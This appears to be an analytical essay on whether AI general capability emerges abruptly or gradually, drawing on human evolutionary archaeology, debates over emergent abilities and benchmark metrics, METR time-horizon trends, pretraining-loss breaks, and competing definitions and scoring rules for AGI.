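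But those graphs of airspeed and altitude bent in the industrial age, not when *Homo sapiens* appeared. Nobody flew for roughly 300,000 years, and then people went from the first balloons to the Moon in less than 200, with no known change in their brains. The graphs measure the consequences of human mental capacities, which can come long after the capacities themselves. Soares could fairly answer that 300,000 years is short by evolutionary standards and that only a species with our kind of mind could have built aircraft. Humans would then be a good example of a general capacity having enormous effects, though not of those effects coming promptly.

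*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that any of a dozen factors could be the "missing piece" that lets an AI pull away from its rivals, as humanity pulled away from other animals. This version of the argument is the closest to the Rubicon expectation and the most vulnerable to the archaeological evidence. Researchers proposed symbolism, language and a late mutation as the missing piece in human evolution, but none of these explains the record on its own. However, Yudkowsky and Soares also mention feedback loops, which can produce a threshold without a missing piece. They write that their case against building superintelligence does not depend on thresholds.

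### Christiano on what evolution selected for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepts that humans made a jump but doesn't think we should expect AI to repeat it. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse version, and that this version will already transform the world. His reply about evolution has three premises.

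1. Abilities that a process selects for tend to improve gradually, while abilities that it does not select for can change abruptly as a by-product.
2. Evolution was not mainly selecting chimpanzees for designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture.
3. AI developers will select for usefulness all along.

He concludes that the human jump provides little evidence about whether AI's usefulness will jump. He adds that natural selection acts on individuals, who gain very little from passing knowledge to the next generation, even though their group may gain a great deal.

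This reply works whether human behaviour changed suddenly or gradually, so the failure of the late-revolution theory does not weaken it. It also fits the longer record fairly well. Human ancestors were making stone tools two million years ago, and children who learned the craft well presumably had an advantage, so evolution had probably been selecting for some cultural skills long before *Homo sapiens*. Progress was slow then, as Christiano would expect. Farming and writing later changed human life much faster, and evolution had not selected for either. But the fit is loose, and Sterelny and Hiscock would explain the same pattern by the slow growth of culture.

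Richard Ngo found the reply plausible but far from fully convincing in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He gave only a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 per cent chance that AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years, and Ngo suspects that a researcher who had never seen a cultural species would not have predicted how much culture could help a species. Developers may also train AI on whatever they can measure and hope that other abilities follow, in which case some of the most important abilities would arise as by-products, as they did in humans.

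Ngo also considers the possibility that culture is simply not worth much until a species can copy accurately. Suppose each attempt to copy a skill succeeds with probability p. The skill then lasts for an average of

1/(1 − p)

attempts. That gives 10 attempts at 90 per cent accuracy, 20 at 95 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. A small, steady improvement in copying could therefore produce a rapid increase in how long knowledge survives. If this is why other animals lack advanced culture, selecting for culture from the start would not have made the path much smoother, and selecting for usefulness might not do so for AI.

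### Pope on cultural transmission

Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that evolution provides no evidence for a sharp left turn, because the human jump had a cause that AI development lacks. An animal learns throughout its life but passes on little besides its genes. Culture let humans pass on some of what they learned. Pope estimated that a brain makes about 1.2 billion small updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of this learning, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

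Pope added that AI developers already train their systems on human knowledge and spend most of their computing power on that training. They have no equally large store of wasted learning to recover, so they should not expect an equally large jump. He thought AI progress could still speed up sharply if AIs did AI research or gathered their own training data. In an exchange about Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope stressed that two situations can look alike but have causes so different that one is no guide to the other.

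Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for training an AI and prefers to compare training with what a person learns in a lifetime. But he thinks Pope explained only part of cultural progress. People generate and transmit ideas, and they also select the good ones and keep building on them. A system that does all of this can go far beyond what anyone taught it. Byrnes thinks the AI models available at the time did very little selecting or building, but he expects later ones to do both. Proof-checking software can do much of the selecting in mathematics, but he notes that few other fields have anything like it.

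The archaeology supports Byrnes on this point. People in southern Africa could pass on beadwork and stone-working but still lost these skills, which can happen in Henrich's model when copying errors outweigh improvements. Pope's explanation does not require a late revolution, but transmission alone would not have been enough. AI would reach the corresponding threshold when a group of AIs could add to knowledge faster than its errors built up, without people to correct them. Training on human knowledge does not by itself get a system past that threshold.

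Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, doubts that we understand the human case well enough to use it as Pope does. Animals already passed things on in many ways besides genes, including teaching, imitation, chemical signals and altered surroundings such as beaver dams. If transmitting more had always brought such a large benefit, it would be odd that it had not evolved earlier. Perhaps something else changed first and made transmitting more worthwhile. Or perhaps ideas began to spread and evolve in their own right, which could have started abruptly with one small innovation. If so, the human case would support those who expect discontinuities.

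Part of this objection confuses transmission with accumulation. Many animals reliably pass on traditions, but Stout and Hecht note that researchers dispute whether any of them accumulate culture. Kulveit's main point is still sound, because Pope's conclusion depends on knowing why behaviour changed, and archaeologists disagree about that. The same uncertainty weakens Soares's argument at least as much. Kulveit accepts this, and is sceptical of strong conclusions from human evolution in either direction.

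### Can gradual change still be fast?

Most of these arguments concern minds, but the economist Robin Hanson was more interested in growth. He describes history as long periods of steady exponential growth separated by a few sudden jumps to new modes. In *Growth Mode Jump Example*, he used the population model of Powell and colleagues to show how one mode might trigger the next. He noted that the gain in skills did not clearly make the human population grow faster until farming began about 10,000 years ago, and asked whether farming required an even denser population or a larger stock of technology.

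The model fits some of the dates so poorly that it is better as an illustration of Hanson's idea than as evidence for it. Yudkowsky also objects to the precision of Hanson's forecasts, such as a world economy that doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. Someone who starts from the history of computer chips instead of farming will get a different answer, and Yudkowsky sees no good way to choose between the two.

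Sarah Constantin reviewed the archaeology and concluded that it is weak evidence against a single, discrete origin of human intelligence. She seems right to call it weak, because a patchy record could hide an early change in the brain that had few visible effects at first. Her conclusion weakens the case for searching for a missing piece, but it barely affects Yudkowsky's argument, which would be just as strong if human intelligence had improved through thousands of small steps.

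A gradual rise in ability can still have an abrupt effect on the world. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander points out that the face of Mount Everest is continuous, but nobody would want to ski down it. In Tom Davidson's model, which Alexander was reviewing, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

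Human abilities had large effects only after people had spent tens of thousands of years building up knowledge and social networks, and farming also became possible only once the climate was suitable. AI systems start with much of that knowledge and with an industrial economy. Their abilities could appear in a scattered order, as ornaments and bone tools did, and still have large effects within a few years.

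## Does general capability in AI arrive as a jump or as separate parts?

AI researchers have far better records than archaeologists. They know how old a model is and who made it, and they can usually run it again on new questions. They still disagree about whether its abilities arrived suddenly, partly because the same improvement can look sudden or gradual depending on the scoring method.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

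In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected cases in which language models scored close to chance until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. They called these "emergent abilities", meaning abilities that only the larger models had and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Arithmetic was a common example. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) repeats a case from a paper by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell. A model with 6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, added three-digit numbers correctly 1 per cent of the time, while one with 175 billion did so 80 per cent of the time.

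Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. They found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One rule gives credit only when the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only when the model ranks the right option first. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, scores rose gradually as models got larger. They also produced jumps in image-recognition networks by scoring them harshly enough.

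Harsh scoring has this effect because most interesting tasks have several parts. Suppose that a task takes 50 steps, that every step has to be right, and that errors are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability p then completes the task with probability

P(success) = p^50.

| Accuracy at each step | Chance of completing all 50 | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 194 |
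| 95% | 7.7% | 13 |
| 97% | 22% | 4.6 |
| 99% | 60% | 1.7 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 1.1 |

On a task that requires 50 correct steps in a row, raising accuracy per step from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts the success rate from about 0.5 per cent to about 60 per cent. Anyone who counted only finished tasks would think the ability had appeared suddenly. Small tests add to this impression because evaluators may record a weak ability as a missing one. A model with a 0.5 per cent chance of success on each task scores zero on a 100-task test about 60 per cent of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues used larger tests and found that some of the smaller models were doing better than chance.

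The same arithmetic suggests that scoring explains only part of the rise in three-digit addition. If an answer has three digits and errors are independent, 1 per cent accuracy on whole sums corresponds to about 22 per cent on each digit, and 80 per cent corresponds to about 93 per cent. The rise per digit is much less dramatic but still large. The two models also differed almost thirtyfold in size, and results from only two models can't show whether the improvement between those sizes was sudden.

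A jump in whole-task success can matter a lot even if the underlying ability rose smoothly. Many people would hand over a job to a system that needed 1.7 attempts on average, but few would if it needed 194, particularly if someone had to check every attempt. If the job were dangerous, the jump would be worrying even if the accuracy of each step had improved gradually. Evaluators who tracked accuracy per step could have seen the jump coming, but only if they knew roughly how many steps the task involved and which of them were hard.

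### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Schaeffer and colleagues left open that some jumps were real, and later researchers found some that were harder to attribute to scoring. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. On several exams, models stayed near chance until their loss fell below a certain level, then began to improve. On multiple-choice exams, the threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer. That measure gives partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot have produced the threshold.

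A single model can also gain an ability abruptly during training. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied how small language models learn to continue a pattern from earlier in a text. The models acquired this ability within a short stretch of training, just as a particular kind of internal circuit formed. The change also produced a bump in the models' loss curve, which normally falls smoothly.

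In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a sudden improvement in a small neural network had a gradual cause. The network was learning to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. It memorised its training examples, and much later it rather abruptly started to get unfamiliar sums right. The researchers looked inside the network and found that the mechanism for addition had been developing for some time before the scores changed. An evaluator who saw only the scores would have dated the ability too late, as archaeologists do when they date a capacity by its first visible use.

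Yangjun Ruan and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could use weaker models to predict several supposedly emergent jumps in ability. Once they placed models on a common scale of ability, these jumps followed a smooth S-shaped curve. So researchers often called an ability "emergent" when they had failed to forecast it with the measures they were using at the time.

All of this evidence concerns particular skills or fairly similar exams. For general capability to jump, many different abilities would have to improve sharply together. We can look for that only with measures that cover a wide range of tasks.

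### Has the pace of progress changed abruptly?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measure of this kind. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced it as the "50%-task-completion time horizon", which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

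Such growth is extremely fast, but a constant doubling time is a steady trend and not a break. The 50-step example helps to explain how it could come about. If a model makes an error at each step with a small probability e, it has an even chance of completing a task of about

n = 0.69/e

steps. That gives 7 steps at 90 per cent accuracy, 69 at 99 per cent and 693 at 99.9 per cent. Each halving of the error rate doubles the length of task a model can do. On this simple picture, errors only have to keep falling by the same proportion for horizons to grow exponentially.

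A break would be a change in the doubling time, and there is good evidence of one around 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well eight curves, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, predict held-out results on four measures. These are METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics tests, an index of coding problems called WeirdML, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Progress had sped up on three of the four. The best description was one straight line for ordinary models and another for "reasoning models", which produce long chains of intermediate text before they answer. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast.

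WeirdML was the only measure that showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for such conditions. The index also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect. The three measures that did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically. This makes it easy to use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

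The break also came at different times for different companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the change of pace in 2024 was a change at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, and METR's judgement that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But nostalgebraist asks why this couldn't be the same speed-up from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had a year earlier. The question is reasonable, because if AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the leading models as a group should by then have been improving about four times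 as fast as they did originally.

The choice of scale is a problem here too. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale of AI capability on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree does on a thermometer. ECI rises in a nearly straight line, while time horizons curve upwards, and Lewis thinks these are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes. If capability were proportional to time horizon, the update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have been a bigger advance than everything before it, which few people believe.

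Lewis's argument undermines attempts to read the size of a leap off a graph. It is less of a problem for the search for breaks, because a smooth change of scale can bend a straight line but can't put a sharp corner in it. However, the time-horizon scale may have something close to a corner. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in how difficult they are for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Even if AI had improved steadily, its time horizon would have risen quickly between 2 and 30 minutes. This could account for some of the earlier acceleration, but not for the speed since March 2025, because the leading models had already passed 30 minutes by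 then.

Another reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's trend is therefore more reliable than any claim that a given model can do 27 hours of work.

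### The break in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is a different kind of measure, based on predicting text rather than completing tasks. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens that actually come next. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

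The numbers look tiny because they apply to a single token. If the logarithms are natural, a year at the old pace would roughly triple the probability a model gives to the right 50-token passage, and a year at the new pace would multiply it by about 2,400. Small changes per token compound over the passage, as small changes per step did in the 50-step task.

This is the clearest recent break in any of the trends, but there are several explanations. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. The post doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits using only a small amount of text. OpenAI may also have failed to correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

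A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), accepts the break in *gw's Shortform* but offers a more ordinary cause. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, then described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the break appeared because OpenAI solved its problems, applied its accumulated improvements all at once and used computing power that it had been unable to exploit. Similarly, the Upper Palaeolithic looked like a revolution in Europe partly because people brought practices that others had developed earlier in Africa.

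Whatever caused the break, loss and capability have often moved separately. By the blog's reading of the data, loss barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the later model was far more capable. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not measure this gain.

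The reverse happened in 2026, when loss broke its trend but ECI and MCI (a capability index that METR uses) did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR's researchers that this happened because models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer outputs.

The recent record contains real breaks in trend, but they happened at different times. Capability indexes began rising faster in 2024 because of OpenAI, Anthropic's models began improving faster in late 2025, and pretraining loss departed from its earlier trend in early 2026. A researcher with only one of these measures could easily have mistaken its break for the moment when AI as a whole changed.

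### How uneven are current systems?

Even a single developer's systems can be much better at some parts of a job than at others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) concerns the coding agents that the company's researchers use to develop new models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the agents' estimated success rate without human help as 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

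Success also depended on task length, though less than the 50-step example suggests. In October 2026 agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. If errors occurred independently at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, and 46 per cent would fall to about 21 per cent. The smaller actual drop may mean that agents catch some of their own mistakes. It may also mean that the long tasks include some that agents nearly always complete and others that they nearly always fail, in which case length matters less than the kind of work.

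Both rates had risen steeply since March, from 23 and 13 per cent. The Rundown AI cautions that the mix of tasks had changed, so researchers may partly have become better at choosing what to delegate. That choice could also affect the gap between monitoring and serving code, but it is unlikely to explain all of a threefold difference. In interviews, researchers also described uneven performance. They complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop", but credited Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with helping to find key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra.

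METR found a similar contrast when it added tasks that call for judgement, which models handled poorly even though they can complete day-long programming tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

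In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this pattern "strange intelligence". It combines superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman performance in others, and can mix brilliant insights with silly errors even within one area. Familiar intelligence, by contrast, has roughly the strengths and weaknesses we are used to in people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be strange, and they reject the common picture in which AI climbs a single scale from narrow tools through human level to superintelligence.

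Part of their objection is that "human level" is a poor mark on any scale. People have moved it before, and stopped treating chess as a pinnacle of intellect once computers could play it. The term is also vague about how to weigh strengths against weaknesses, and it favours whatever our species does well. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, and a standard based on dolphins would count against humans because we cannot communicate by echolocation.

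Their deeper objection is that the scale may have nothing to measure. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to reach many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. This ability varies by degree along an enormous number of dimensions, because there are so many possible goals and environments. Someone could weight each dimension and calculate a total, but equally sensible weights could give a very different total.

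Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that failing an easy task does not by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that a high score on an IQ test does not show that it has broad abilities. Archaeologists reached a similar view about beads, which are not enough to settle whether a people had the full range of modern abilities, whether they are found or missing. But if general intelligence means succeeding across a wide range of tasks, then failing across a wide range of tasks must be evidence that a system lacks it, however strange the system is.

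### What would a common factor show?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument about weights would matter less if systems good at one thing were usually good at everything else, because most sensible weightings would then rank them in the same order. There is quite strong evidence that current models are like this. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern they summarise with a general factor called *g*. Lewis notes that AI models show much the same pattern across benchmarks, which makes a single number such as ECI possible.

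In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. The scores were positively correlated across tests, and a general factor accounted for much of the variation. But in a 2023 study of 29 models on 27 tasks, Ryan Burnell and colleagues needed three factors to explain the scores. They interpreted these as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

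These findings count against the idea that AI abilities arrive in a completely scattered order. A model that is better at mathematics is usually better at law exams too. A common factor is therefore useful for predicting performance and for judging which of two models is generally stronger.

Factor analysis measures how models differ from one another, so it does not detect weaknesses they all share. Finding a single factor is therefore not evidence that any model is good at everything. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on coding and 5, 10 and 15 on research judgement. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so a single factor explains all the differences between the models, yet every model is far better at coding than at judgement. People could agree about which model was best and still disagree about whether it had reached human level, depending on how much weight they gave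 to judgement.

A common factor can arise without a single underlying ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out more than a century ago that tests would be correlated if each drew on many small, independent abilities and the selections overlapped. If every test used a random half of these abilities, the correlation between any two tests would be about 0.5, even with no general ability. In AI, the explanation could be simpler still, because a company with more computing power and better data can improve many skills at once. Similarly, a larger or better-connected population might maintain beadwork, bone tools and fine stone points without any difference in people's brains.

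Ilić and Gignac left open whether their factor reflected intelligence or something closer to achievement. The samples are also a problem, because many published models are variants of one another. Correlations will be high in a group that runs from very weak to very strong models, but they might shrink among the leading models alone. Researchers also choose which benchmarks to include. If almost all of them have answers that are easy to check, the factor may reflect little of models' ability to do work that is hard to check, which is where METR found them weakest.

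### Is general intelligence a collection of skills?

Kilov, a philosopher, accepts that AI may never have a single general ability, but denies that this would disqualify it from being intelligent. He is replying to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence. They define a capability as skill at a particular task, and intelligence as doing "more with less" by finding a compact idea and adapting it to many problems. Their main example is the inverse square law, which describes gravity, light and electric force. They regard a vast collection of specialised calculators as "more with more", and therefore not intelligent.

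Kilov answers that most human thinking would fail this test. In a 1980 experiment, Gick and Holyoak had people read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. They then asked the participants how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one version of the experiment, only 3 of 15 people solved the problem when nobody told them that the story was relevant. In other versions, 76 to 100 per cent solved it with a hint.

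Experts don't seem to be much more flexible. Surgeons' years of practice did not predict how well they did on a keyhole surgery simulator. Chess masters' superior memory for positions largely disappears when the pieces are placed at random. Expert bridge players found it harder than weaker players to adapt when researchers changed the rules. In 1998 Garry Kasparov drew 3–3 with an opponent he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier, because this time both had computers to calculate tactics. Kilov infers that much of Kasparov's advantage had come from a specialised skill that a machine could supply.

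He therefore suggests that AGI might be an "archipelago of experts", with millions of separate skills and few connections between them. He argues that if we count human experts as intelligent despite their narrowness, we should count such a system as intelligent too. On this view, generality need not arrive at a particular moment, because developers would keep adding skills until the system had enough of them.

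The argument works well against a definition that demands elegant general principles, but less well against the idea that people have a general capacity to learn. Kilov's evidence shows that a surgeon's skill does not carry over to other tasks, but the same person could have trained as an accountant or a bridge player instead. Krakauer and colleagues point out that people can pick up a new task from a few minutes of spoken instruction, while other primates need long training by trial and error. Skills that look separate may therefore depend on a shared ability to learn new ones.

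Two AI systems with identical scores on a thousand existing tasks could differ greatly in how well they handle a new one. The first may have needed separate training for each task, while the second can learn a new task from instructions and a little practice. An evaluator could tell them apart by inventing an unfamiliar task and recording how much instruction and practice each system needs to do it well.

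## How do definitions of AGI turn an uneven profile into a threshold?

To decide whether an AI system has reached AGI, somebody has to turn its capability profile, meaning its separate scores across many abilities, into a pass or a fail. The verdict depends on which abilities they include, how they combine the scores and where they set the pass mark.

### What the main definitions count

Early definitions of AGI left nearly all of this open. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* quotes Gubrud's 1997 definition, which covered systems usable in "essentially any phase of operations where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". Goertzel's book required, among other things, that a system could learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built. Gubrud's standard is mostly about work and Goertzel's is partly about learning, and people still argue about which matters more.

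*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a grid. The grid separated narrow systems from general ones and graded their performance from "emerging" to "superhuman". A "competent" AGI had to reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and an "expert" one the 90th. The paper placed ChatGPT at the lowest level of general AI. Requiring success on only "most" tasks is lenient, because a system could completely fail a minority of them, even important ones, and still qualify.

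*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines an AGI as a system that scores 100 points across ten broad abilities. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from about a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, divided among its component skills. Mathematics, for example, has 2 points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus.

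| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

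In August 2026 the project website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57 per cent figure does not show how current models perform.

The scale also stops at 10 points for each ability. GPT-5 already scored 10 in mathematics, so a later model that proved famous conjectures would score no higher. The total therefore measures how many ordinary human abilities a system lacks, but not how far it exceeds people in the others.

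The total also depends on how the list divides up the mind. Three of the ten abilities concern memory, where GPT-5 was weakest. Merging them into one ability and weighting the resulting eight equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57 to about 65 per cent. Mellars's list of modern behaviours had the same problem, since some of its extra entries came from splitting old ones.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, from March 2026, also lists ten faculties, though some are different. It includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), and leaves speed to be measured separately. The paper proposes giving the same unpublished tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Each system would get a percentile for each faculty, showing what share of the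 sample it had beaten. The paper gives no formula for an overall score, and its example profiles are of imaginary systems because several faculties still lack good tests.

They do describe some reference points. A system above the human median on all ten faculties should perform well in many real-world settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

The first landmark is harder to reach than "median" suggests, because far fewer than half of people are above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, about one person in 1,000 would be. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, one in 11 would be. Most of the adults in the sample would therefore fail, much as some groups of *Homo sapiens* failed archaeologists' checklists, so calling this standard "human level" could mislead. There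 is still a case for holding a machine to it, because people can choose work that suits them, while a company may put one AI system into thousands of different jobs.

### How the rule for combining scores changes the verdict

The table compares two invented systems under four rules. The first system has nine perfect abilities and one very poor one, while the second is fairly good at everything.

| Rule | Nine abilities at 1.0, one at 0.1 | All ten abilities at 0.75 |
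|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Geometric mean | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.75 |

With a pass mark of 0.8, the uneven system is an AGI only by the arithmetic mean. The rule can also change which system is ahead, since the uneven one leads under the first two rules and trails under the last two.

All four rules belong to one family. For n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is

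M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p).

The result is the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p falls without limit. Lowering p therefore makes it harder for a high score to compensate for a low one.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean lets strengths compensate for weaknesses too easily. Reasoning depends on working memory, and learning depends on long-term memory, so a severe weakness in one ability should hold back the rest. But the minimum is too strict for tracking progress, because it changes only when the worst ability does. Fourati therefore averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. Applied to a version of the earlier scores in which GPT-5 had 58 per cent, this method gives GPT-5 24 per cent and GPT-4 7 per cent.

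Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 per cent overall while scoring zero for storing memories, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. This is good advice, but a reader who wants to know whether AGI has arrived will probably look only at the total.

Fourati's measure also has a weakness, because it is extremely sensitive to scores near zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero however good the other scores were, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If GPT-5 had scored 1 per cent for storing memories instead of 0, its coherence score would have been about 36 per cent rather than 24. Few memory tests could reliably distinguish 0 from 1 per cent. Fourati also considers a hypothetical GPT-5 that scores 30 per cent for storing memories, with its other scores unchanged. By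 the formula, its coherence score would rise from 24 to about 55 per cent, while its arithmetic mean would rise only from 58 to 61.

Fourati supports the lower figures by comparing them with difficult benchmarks. GPT-5's 24 per cent is fairly close to the 10 to 18 per cent that versions of it scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and GPT-4's 7 per cent is close to its 6 per cent on a hard reasoning test. This is weak support because benchmark designers decide how hard to make their tests, so there is no reason why percentages on different scales should match.

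The argument about bottlenecks is better, but it is weaker if something else can do the weak ability's job. *A Definition of AGI* describes how developers work around poor memory by giving a model very long documents to read each time, or software that searches for facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of generality. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, takes nearly the opposite view in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He thinks a system must be able to learn and adapt to its user's needs, but considers it a detail whether it does so by changing its internal parameters or by writing notes to itself.

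*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* is closer to Brockman's view and recommends that evaluators test a whole system with its built-in tools. The researchers admit that this is a bit like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Whether tools count could matter more than which mean is used. If GPT-5 had scored the hypothetical 30 per cent for storing memories by using notes, its arithmetic-mean and coherence scores would have been only about 6 points apart, because most of the original gap came from its zero for storing memories.

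An evaluator also needs a rule for combining repeated attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models simple questions in families of four related ones. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of individual questions correctly. They scored 100 per cent when one success per family was enough, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to get all four right. Much of that drop is expected, since a model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row about 89 per cent of the time. But 73 per cent of wrong answers across the models involved visual perception, so even in November 2026 an easy test could expose a particular weakness.

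### A standard built from human differences

Psychologists designed their test batteries to measure how people differ, so they had less reason to test abilities that almost every healthy adult has. These batteries could therefore fail to show that a machine lacks one of those abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues partly guard against this by adding some very basic tasks, such as recalling what a user discussed yesterday. GPT-5 scored zero on tasks like this one.

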